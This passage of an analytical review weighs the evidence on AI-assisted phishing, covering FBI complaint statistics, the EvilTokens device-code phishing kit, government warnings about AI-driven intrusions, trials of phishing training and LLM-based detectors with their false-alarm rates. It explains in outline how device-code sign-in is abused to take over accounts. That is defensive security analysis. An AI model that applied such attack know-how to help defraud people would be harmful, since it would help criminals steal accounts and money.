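The twelvefold difference in average phishing losses in the table is more likely to come from who mentions AI in a complaint than from AI making phishing more lucrative. Many people who report phishing have probably lost nothing. Someone who has lost thousands of dollars has more reason to write a long complaint and speculate about how the fraud worked, and so to mention AI. A few very large losses could also raise the average considerably when there are only 803 complaints. In tech support and romance fraud, the AI-related complaints have lower average losses than the others.

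A more basic limitation is that the complaints don't record how many messages the criminals sent. A gang that found ten victims with a thousand messages would look the same in these tables as one that needed a million. Calculating the success rate per message requires the number of messages as well as the number of victims, and profit would also depend on the gang's costs.

The complaints are only slightly more useful for measuring volume. Strozniak (2026) reports that people filed nearly 300,000 phishing complaints in 2023, 193,000 in 2024 and 191,561 in 2025. If AI had greatly increased the phishing that people notice and report, these numbers would probably have risen. However, the fall does not show that criminals sent fewer messages, because spam filters may have stopped more of them and people may have tired of reporting the rest.

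Among people aged 60 and over, by contrast, phishing complaints doubled from 23,252 in 2024 to 48,064 in 2025, and losses almost quadrupled, from $20 million to $77 million. Part of the increase may come from better records. For 2023, the FBI lists only 2,856 phishing complaints from this age group, which is implausibly few out of nearly 300,000, and people do not have to give their age. The FBI did not record the AI label for these complaints in 2023 or 2024, so its figures cannot show whether AI contributed to the rise.

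### EvilTokens

Investigations of particular attacks give better evidence of what criminals do with AI. One of the best-documented cases of 2026 is EvilTokens, a service that rents phishing tools to other criminals for attacking Microsoft 365 business accounts. Paubox reports that it appeared on the messaging app Telegram in mid-February, with subscriptions at $600, $1,000 and $1,500. The package included AI-generated phishing messages, templates for automated campaigns and a way to track targets in real time.

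The attack abuses device code authentication, a legitimate way of signing in. Help Net Security's *AI-enabled device code phishing campaign exploits OAuth flow for account takeover* explains that this method exists for devices that cannot show a normal login page. The device displays a short code, and the user enters it in a browser on another device. In the attack, the code belongs to a login that the criminal has started, so a victim who enters it lets the criminal into the account. This also gets around the login check that many organisations require on top of a password.

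AI wrote at least some of the messages that led victims to this step. According to WeLiveSecurity, the blog of the security company ESET, the messages often looked like invoices, shared documents or calendar invitations. The attackers also checked whether an account was active, sometimes 10 to 15 days before they sent the phishing message.

Microsoft found that the campaign had a higher success rate than earlier attacks of this kind, and attributes the improvement to automation and to software that generated login codes dynamically. Such codes normally expire after 15 minutes, so a code sent in advance may be useless by the time the victim reads the message. Ordinary software can request a new code without a language model. WeLiveSecurity's summary of Microsoft's findings also credits messages tailored to the recipient, but because the campaign combined these with the dynamic codes, its success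 rate does not measure how much the writing contributed.

The number of victims is also uncertain. Paubox writes that EvilTokens had compromised more than 340 organisations within five weeks, while WeLiveSecurity writes that a campaign had targeted more than 340. Compromising that many organisations is far more serious than targeting them. Neither number gives a success rate without the number of messages sent.

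The evidence on volume is stronger. Paubox reports that device code phishing rose by 1,380% between the second half of 2025 and the first four months of 2026. More than half of the incidents belonged to two large waves. This is a rise in one technique, and some criminals may have switched to it from other kinds of phishing. EvilTokens also gave its customers a complete kit, which could have increased the number of attacks even if people had written the messages. At the three cents per email measured in the Braunschweig experiment, the price of the cheapest subscription would cover about 20,000 personalized emails, so customers were probably paying mostly for the login tools rather than the writing.

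The security company Sekoia published a two-part analysis of EvilTokens in March 2026, and Microsoft confirmed the scale of the campaign in April. Talos, the threat research group at the network equipment company Cisco, later examined code that a related website sent to visitors' browsers. The code showed what customers could do inside an account and how the kit tried to keep researchers from analysing it. This is good evidence of what the service offered, but not of how often criminals used each feature or whether it made them more money.

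### Other criminal uses of AI

In June 2026, the FBI and Google acted against another phishing service, Outsider Enterprise. Fadilpašić (2026) reports in *FBI takes out huge AI-powered phishing service using over a million URLs* that the service stole credit card data and passwords, and that the authorities seized servers, Telegram bots and money. Sweezy (2026), in *FBI And Google Crush AI Scam Ring Behind 1.59 Million Phishing URLs*, describes the case as part of a wider trend towards industrial-scale text message scams, which makes the case closer to the BYU study than EvilTokens is.

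The 1.59 million URLs suggest a very large operation, but they don't show how many messages were sent or how many people fell victim. Ordinary software can create URLs in bulk, so the total doesn't measure what AI contributed. The description "AI-powered" is also unclear, because it could mean anything from writing the texts to building the fake websites.

Criminals also use AI to produce video. SC Media's *FBI warns of scammers impersonating agency online* (2026) describes AI-generated videos of senior FBI officials that directed people to copies of the IC3 website. Victims who tried to report a crime there gave their details to scammers, who could then defraud them again. Investigators could tell from the videos themselves that AI was used, which is much harder with a short text message.

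AI developers may have better evidence about text, because they can often see what a customer asked a model to write. In a commentary on Anthropic's first year of threat reports, the law firm Mishcon de Reya argues that an attacker whom a company would once have dismissed as low risk may now be a much greater threat. If so, AI could lead to more attacks by adding attackers.

An AI developer that bans an account used to write phishing messages can document the attempt, but it usually cannot see whether anyone received the messages or clicked on them. It also has no record of criminals who run an open model on their own computers. Reports on banned accounts are therefore much better at showing that criminals use AI than at measuring how many do or how well it works.

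### The government warnings of late 2026

On 24 November 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The NCSC was describing software in which AI agents search for and exploit weaknesses in computer systems. Security professionals developed such tools to test their clients' defences, and criminals have since adopted them. The tools are faster and more thorough than people working without them, cost little to run and learn immediately from failed attempts.

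The NCSC found no new kinds of weakness in these attacks and judged that good security practice would have prevented nearly everything it had seen. Its examples include a forgotten access key and an unprotected connection between programs. Martin's account does not mention phishing, and the NCSC post that published the warning, *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, is also about attacks by AI agents on computer systems.

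The FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks* (2026), issued on 5 December, also concerns break-ins. It describes campaigns since at least October against organisations around the world, including governments and law enforcement. Attackers used AI to automate stages of a break-in, from the first search for weaknesses to the theft of data. One of their tools was Artex, which the NCSC had also identified. *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (Skinner, 2026) explains that the FBI writes "super intelligence" because an executive order requires that term in place of "artificial intelligence". The term does not mean the attackers had a superhuman system.

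The FBI tells organisations to look for signs such as sudden bursts of network traffic and new accounts created within seconds. These signs come from software attacking other software, and have little to do with whether a person believes a text message. Phishing can still be part of the same attack, because it is one way to steal a password, and the FBI lists the use of newly discovered credentials as typical of AI agents. But the warning is not evidence that AI-written phishing messages have become more common or more successful.

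These warnings fit what the NCSC had expected. In an assessment of the years to 2027, it judged that AI's most significant effect on cyberattacks would very likely come from finding and exploiting software flaws. In its annual review (*The impact of AI on cyber threat*, 2026), the NCSC expects AI to increase attackers' speed, scale and efficiency, but not to change their goals fundamentally.

Mishcon de Reya cites figures from the telecommunications company Verizon that are consistent with this. Attackers got in through software flaws in 31% of breaches, up from 20% a year earlier, and such flaws overtook stolen credentials as the most common starting point. The figures alone do not show that AI caused the change, and phishing could have grown in absolute terms while its share fell.

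### What simulated phishing could add

Security companies could supply the click rates that crime records lack. Many run simulated phishing for employers, sending staff harmless messages to test or train them. They know how many messages they sent and who clicked, and a single company may have data from thousands of employers. They could therefore compare the click rates of AI-written and human-written messages far more precisely than a university can.

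Suppose the human-written emails had a click rate of 5.8%, the figure Reuters gave for Proofpoint's clients, and the AI-written ones had a rate of 6.8%. By the formula used earlier for the BYU study, a company would need to send about 9,300 emails of each kind for an 80% chance of detecting this difference. A large company could easily send that many.

However, a large sample cannot correct an unfair comparison. If a company sends AI-written messages to new clients and human-written ones to staff it has trained for years, the AI-written messages will seem more effective even if both are equally well written. To compare them fairly, the company would have to assign the messages at random and give several human writers the same information as the AI.

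A company's choice of measure can also make a small difference sound large. If AI raised the click rate from 4% to 5%, the company could truthfully advertise AI phishing as 25% more effective, although only one more email in a hundred had worked. Employers also often let simulated messages through their spam filters, which a criminal's message has to get past, so the click rate is little help in estimating how many real messages would arrive.

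The companies that collect these data usually sell training or filters, so they benefit when AI phishing looks dangerous and have less reason to publish a result that shows no difference. Their results may still be correct, but a claim that AI beats human attackers deserves little weight unless the company also publishes the number of messages, how it assigned them and who wrote the human ones. The companies that investigated EvilTokens have the same commercial interest, but several of them examined the service, and other researchers can check code more easily than a click rate from private clients.

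Surveys are a poor substitute for click data. A survey by the security company Darktrace found that 87% of security professionals were seeing more AI-driven threats, and that half of security leaders counted highly personalized phishing among their biggest worries. Their experience is relevant, but like the victims who complain to the FBI, they can't tell from a well-written phishing message whether AI wrote it.

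## Which defences have been tested

KSL reports that the BYU researchers recommend typing a website's address instead of following a link, and contacting the supposed sender through a phone number or other route already known to be genuine. They also advise people not to give out passwords, ID numbers, financial details or security codes in response to an unexpected request, and to report suspicious messages to their workplace or school. Francia added that nobody should trust a text from an unknown number, even if it mentions personal details.

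The warning about personal details follows from the study, in which messages written from a line or two of information about a person convinced many participants. The correct name of someone's employer in a text is therefore poor evidence that the sender is genuine.

The remaining defences are general good practice that the study did not test. The printed sheets showed no sender's number, so the study could not test the effect of distrusting unknown numbers, and no participant typed an address, called a supposed sender or reported anything. Typing the address is still sensible because it avoids the link, however convincing the message is. The researchers also suggest running links through checking sites such as VirusTotal. A warning from such a site is useful, but a clean result is only weak evidence that a link is safe, because an attacker can register a new address that nobody has reported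 yet.

These defences only work if people remember to use them when they are busy. Employers try to build that habit through training, and researchers have measured how well the training works.

### The hospital trial

Ho, Mirian and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, analysed a trial with 19,789 employees of UC San Diego Health, a hospital system. The hospital randomly assigned staff to five groups of about 3,950. In eight roughly monthly rounds in 2023, each employee received simulated phishing emails from a set of ten. In the control group, anyone who clicked saw an error page. In the other four groups, a click led to a training page, which was either static or interactive and gave either general advice or advice about that email.

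Training helped very little. Across the ten emails, the click rate averaged just under 14% in the control group and was 1.7 percentage points lower in the trained groups, or one fewer click for about every 58 emails. After adjusting for the choice of email and other differences, the odds ratio was 0.905 (95% confidence interval 0.863 to 0.950), so the reduction is unlikely to be due to chance.

The choice of email affected click rates far more. About 2% of recipients clicked on a message about a suspended email account, and 31% clicked on one about a change to vacation policy. By the end of the trial, 56% of all employees had clicked at least once.

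The effect was small partly because only people who clicked saw the training. The four trained groups had about 15,800 members but only 9,049 first-time training sessions, so roughly two in five never saw a training page. The 1.7-point effect is an average that includes these people, and the effect on someone who reads the page could be larger. But few people read it, since more than half of the sessions ended within ten seconds and employees completed only 24% of them.

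People who completed an interactive session had 19% lower odds of clicking later than people who received interactive training but did not complete it. Ho and colleagues point out that completing a static page brought no such benefit, which suggests that the interactive lesson taught something. However, part of the difference may arise because more careful people were more likely to finish the interactive lesson, which required answering every question, while finishing a static page only required scrolling to a button.

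The hospital's compulsory annual security course made no detectable difference either. Employees who had just taken it clicked about as often as those who had taken it a year earlier.

### Other evidence on training

*Breaking Bad Email Habits* (Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues, 2026) found something similar at another large university. The study covered 192,840 simulated phishing emails that 19,341 faculty and staff received between 2016 and 2020. People who clicked on one email, and so saw a training page, clicked on the next one 20% of the time, compared with 9% for people who had not clicked. Most of that gap came from lasting differences between people. After adjusting for them, the researchers estimate that a click and its training page together raised the chance of clicking on the next email by 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points.

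On average, people were no safer after the page. The data can't show whether they would have done worse without it, because everyone who clicked was sent to one. The design of the page seemed to matter. The increase largely disappeared after pages that addressed emotions and mental shortcuts or explicitly urged people to report, and grew slightly after pages that showed an annotated copy of the email.

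Tóth, Dubniczky and colleagues (2025), in *Sustaining Cyber Awareness*, reached a much more favourable conclusion. They followed more than 1,300 employees at 20 companies through 2024. Anyone who fell for a simulated email had to finish a short course before returning to work. The emails' success rate halved within six months.

Compulsory training may well work better than a page people can close. But every employee was in the programme, so there was no untrained group for comparison. The emails also varied widely in how many people they fooled, with one fooling 36% of recipients and two fooling nobody. An employer that sent the hospital trial's vacation email in January and its account email in June would have seen clicks fall by more than 90% without any training. The randomized trial is therefore much better evidence about the size of the effect, although it covers only one organisation.

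None of these studies tested training against messages that an AI had written for each recipient. At Braunschweig, automated personalization raised the click rate by about 4.5 percentage points among staff who had public information about them, more than twice the reduction from training at the hospital. The settings were too different for a precise comparison, but the usual training seems unlikely to cancel out the advantage of personalization.

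### Counting passwords and reports

Clicks are also an incomplete measure of harm. Someone who follows a link may notice the fraud and close the page before typing in a password that would give the attacker access. Counting clicks also misses people who help colleagues by reporting the message. Ho and colleagues measured only clicks, so their trial cannot show whether training protected passwords or encouraged reports.

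Pistachio, a company that sells phishing training, makes the case for measuring all three. Its report, *A Year of Phishing Behaviour in SMB and Mid-Market Organisations*, draws on 2.47 million simulated emails, but its findings come from the 648 organisations with a complete year of data, which had 123,692 users. On their first test, 1.57% of users gave up their login details. Over the year, 28.5% of IT staff clicked at least once, so technical knowledge does not guarantee safety.

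Pogorelec (2026), in *Companies may be measuring phishing resilience the wrong way*, reports that clicks and surrendered passwords rose for six months and then fell. Between months six and twelve, clicks fell by 27%, surrendered passwords by 41% and user reports by 19%. By the end, users reported 1.8 emails for every one they clicked.

These figures are weak evidence on whether training caused the improvement. There was no untrained group for comparison, the stages covered overlapping but different sets of people, and the calculation starts from the worst point in the year. Users also received 20% fewer tests at the later stage, an average of 2.8 rather than 3.5. If the percentages describe clicks per person, this difference alone would explain the fall in reports and most of the fall in clicks, but not all of the fall in surrendered passwords, which is the most encouraging result in the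 analysis.

Reports and clicks both fell, and the ratio of reports to clicks rose only because clicks fell faster. The higher ratio is a limited gain for a security team that relies on reports for early warnings.

A single report of a phishing email can protect many people, because the security team can then remove copies from other inboxes and block the site behind the link. In the data from Hydari and colleagues, recipients reported 5.6% of simulated emails. At that rate, if people decide independently, an email sent to 100 employees has a 99.7% chance of being reported at least once, compared with 5.6% for an email sent to one person.

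Personalization could weaken this defence, since each recipient gets different text. Sophos argues in *Phake phishing* that phishing is very rarely aimed at a single individual, and that even unique emails usually share servers and other infrastructure. The first point is becoming less reliable as personalization gets cheaper, but the second still holds for an attacker who sends a thousand different emails that all link to the same website.

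Reporting phishing has to be easy. *Phishing your staff*, from the British security research centre CREST, recommends a reporting button and feedback for people who use it. BYU's advice to report suspicious texts is harder to follow, because the owner of a private phone usually has no security team to report them to.

### The reply from training's defenders

Roger Grimes, who works for KnowBe4, one of the largest sellers of security training, replied to the hospital trial in *Does cybersecurity awareness training deliver any value?* He acknowledges that his job gives him a bias. He argues that studies like the trial are limited and do not run training as his company recommends, with lessons and simulated phishing at least once a month. He says the share of people who click falls from over 30% among new customers to under 5%. KnowBe4's newer *2026 Phishing by Industry Benchmarking Report*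 gives similar figures, with a starting rate of 33.2% and an average reduction of 87% after a year, which would leave about 4%.

The objection about frequency is partly fair. The hospital sent simulated emails about once a month but required its full course, which used KnowBe4's own material, only once a year. The before-and-after figures have the same weakness as those from the 20 companies, because people may learn to recognise the tests and the later emails may be easier to spot. Without a control group, a fall of 87% can't be attributed to training.

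Grimes also says that four in ten companies have a data breach each year, while fewer than 3% of KnowBe4's customers have ever had one while they were customers. The difference may not all be due to training, because companies that pay for training probably spend more on other security too, and KnowBe4 may not hear about every breach. His argument that people have to deal with what technical defences miss is stronger, because any phishing message an employee sees has already got past the filters.

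A better argument for training, which Grimes does not make, is that the hospital trial measured only what the extra lessons added. The control group had also taken the annual course and knew that simulated phishing took place. Because the trial did not compare trained staff with people who had never heard of phishing, it does not show that an employer could stop telling staff about it.

Other specialists blame the form of the training. IEEE (2025), a professional body for engineers, quotes its member Steven Furnell as saying success depends on the form of training and the effort put into supporting users. Another member, Elyson De La Cruz, suggests that too many simulations tire people out. The hospital data do not support that explanation, since employees completed 23% of first sessions and 24% of repeat sessions. A third, Kayne McGladrey, points out that training usually teaches people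 to look for bad grammar and odd formatting, which AI-written messages need not have. This is a good reason to change what the training teaches. Czybik and colleagues recommend including personalized phishing, but their experiment did not test whether this helps.

### Automated detection

Software can stop a message before anyone has to judge it. Conventional filters check whether the sender's address is authentic, whether the link or server has a bad reputation, and whether the text resembles known scams. Personalized phishing weakens the last check because each text is new. An LLM can also estimate how suspicious a message's purpose is, and the filter then flags every message that scores above a chosen threshold. A lower threshold catches more phishing but flags more genuine mail.

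Heiding and colleagues report in their 2026 article that Claude 3.5 Sonnet detected phishing with 97.25% accuracy and no false alarms. The test used 381 emails, 363 of them phishing. The percentage matches 353 out of 363, so it appears to be the share of phishing emails that the model detected. AI models had written 301 of the phishing emails, all of them personalized. Even if all ten misses were among these, the model detected almost 97% of them.

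The result on false alarms is much weaker, because the test included only 18 genuine emails. Making no mistakes on 18 emails is consistent with a true false-alarm rate as high as 18%. Heiding and colleagues acknowledge that the imbalance limits what they can say about ordinary email. Their AI-written emails also all came from one set of instructions, and Claude itself had written 101 of them. A criminal using different instructions might produce emails that are harder to catch, while models newer than this 2024 one might detect more.

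Like the classifier that the BYU researchers trained, a phishing filter can raise more false alarms than correct warnings when the messages it looks for are rare. Suppose it checks 10,000 messages, of which 100 (1%) are phishing. At a detection rate of 97.25%, it catches about 97 of them. If it also wrongly flags just 1% of the 9,900 genuine messages, it raises 99 false alarms, so more than half of its warnings are wrong.

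Two other studies provide rates for the same calculation. *PiMRef* (2025) describes a detector that compares claims in an email with outside facts. Even a well-written, personalized email can claim to come from an organisation that does not use the sender's address. The detector caught 90.7% to 93.1% of phishing emails in standard collections, with a false-alarm rate of 0.81%. The same study tested existing detectors on 14,672 AI-written emails based on 681 public profiles, and found that such emails could evade all three main types of detector.

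Stavrakas, Crichigno and Hikmet tested an AI assistant that investigates an email and gives the reader a verdict with reasons (*A Defensive Mirroring Framework for Explainable Detection of AI-Enabled Spear Phishing*). Without help, 70 participants identified 50% of phishing emails and wrongly suspected 50% of genuine ones, no better than guessing. With the assistant, another 67 participants identified 99.1% of phishing emails and wrongly suspected 2.9% of genuine ones.

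| Detector | Phishing caught, of 100 | Genuine messages flagged, of 9,900 | Share of warnings that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heiding and colleagues, no false alarms as observed | 97 | 0 | 0% |
| The same, if the false-alarm rate is 1% | 97 | 99 | 51% |
| The same, if the false-alarm rate is 18% | 97 | 1,782 | 95% |
| *PiMRef* | 91 to 93 | 80 | 46% to 47% |
| Stavrakas and colleagues, people with the assistant | 99 | 287 | 74% |

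The assistant looks nearly perfect in the experiment, where half of the emails were phishing, but if only 1% were phishing, about three in four of its warnings would be false. Participants may also have accepted its verdicts without judging the emails themselves, in which case their results mostly measure the assistant's accuracy. If it misjudges an unfamiliar kind of attack, they may accept that verdict too.

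Even the lowest of the realistic false-alarm rates, 0.81%, would be a problem for large organisations. According to HealthTech's *Out Phishing* (2025), UC San Diego Health receives about 30 million emails a month and blocks half of them. If nearly all of the remaining 15 million are genuine, that rate would mean about 120,000 genuine emails flagged every month. Staff would probably start to ignore so many mistaken warnings, and a hospital can't safely delete the flagged emails instead.

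Giving the model more context can reduce false alarms. Al Barwani, Amara Korba and Anwar (2026), in *User-Centric Phishing Detection*, found that LLMs on their own often mistake genuine emails for phishing. Their system adds context by retrieving some of the recipient's earlier genuine emails and checking the reputation of the links. With one model, Llama4-Scout, this cut false alarms by 66.7%. In the example of 10,000 messages, that would reduce false alarms from 297 to 99. The system has to read the recipient's past mail, which not everyone will want.

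All of these tests used email. Text messages have no subject line or detailed record of their route, and are often only a sentence or two long, so the detection rates may not apply to messages like those in the BYU study.

### Protection after someone is deceived

Some phishing messages will get past both filters and people, so it helps to limit what an attacker gains by deceiving someone. Passkeys do this by replacing passwords. A passkey is a pair of cryptographic keys, one held by the website and the other by the user's device or password manager. When the user signs in, the site sends a random challenge, the device signs it with its key, and the site checks the signature. The browser allows this only on the site where the user created the passkey, so the passkey does not work on an imitation site, and the user has no password to type in, however convincing the message was.

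The codes that many services send as a second login step lack this protection. A victim can type the code into a fake page, and the criminal can enter it on the real one seconds later. Fortra's *2025 Phishing Simulation Benchmark Report* (2025) describes ready-made phishing kits that get around such extra steps. Ho and colleagues suggest that hardware login keys, and password managers that fill in a password only on the correct site, may give organisations more for their money than training, though they note that these tools have practical problems too. Their trial did not test the tools, so this recommendation is based on how the tools work.

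Passkeys protect only the login. Fortra also reports that some criminals now steal the token that keeps a user signed in, or take over the device itself, neither of which requires the password. If a site still accepts a password as a fallback, criminals can still phish it. The EvilTokens attack would also get past a passkey, because the victim signs in on the genuine site and unknowingly approves the criminal's session. Typing the address by hand, as the BYU researchers advise, would not stop that attack either. Organisations that do not need device-code sign-in can switch it off.

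No login method stops someone from willingly sending money. To reduce that risk, companies can require a second person to approve large payments. They can also require staff to confirm any new bank details by calling a number already on file, since the criminal may answer a number given in the message. BYU similarly advises people to use a known contact.

A second check works only if it is independent. If a false invoice would fool each of two employees 10% of the time, and they examine it separately, it will fool both only 1% of the time. If the second employee approves whatever the first has signed, the figure stays at 10%. Criminals can also keep each payment below the amount that triggers the check. A private person persuaded to invest by a new online friend usually has no second approver, although a bank may question or delay the transfer.

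### Limiting public information

Czybik and colleagues propose making personalization harder by limiting the public information that someone can link to an email address. Almost half of the employees at Braunschweig already had this protection, because the software found nothing about them. For the rest, removing the information would prevent more than two in five clicks if it lowered the click rate from 10.4% (automated spear phishing) to 5.9% (generic phishing).

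Expecting people to remove their personal information from the internet is probably optimistic. Researchers, salespeople and public officials need strangers to be able to find them, and old pages, social media and stolen databases are difficult to clean up. Removing only some of the information might backfire. The automated emails at Braunschweig had their lowest click rate among people with the longest profiles, and if that was because the software had too much to sort through, trimming a long profile to its essentials would help the attacker. The experiment did not test the effect of removing information.

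It makes sense to start by hiding the details that are most useful to a scammer and least useful to the public, such as the names of coworkers and shared projects. The BYU team's later survey compared four levels of detail, and its results suggest that hiding enough to take an attacker down two levels would cut the odds of people saying they would click by about 39%. But few people can hide where they work, and the most convincing messages in the pilot needed little more than that.
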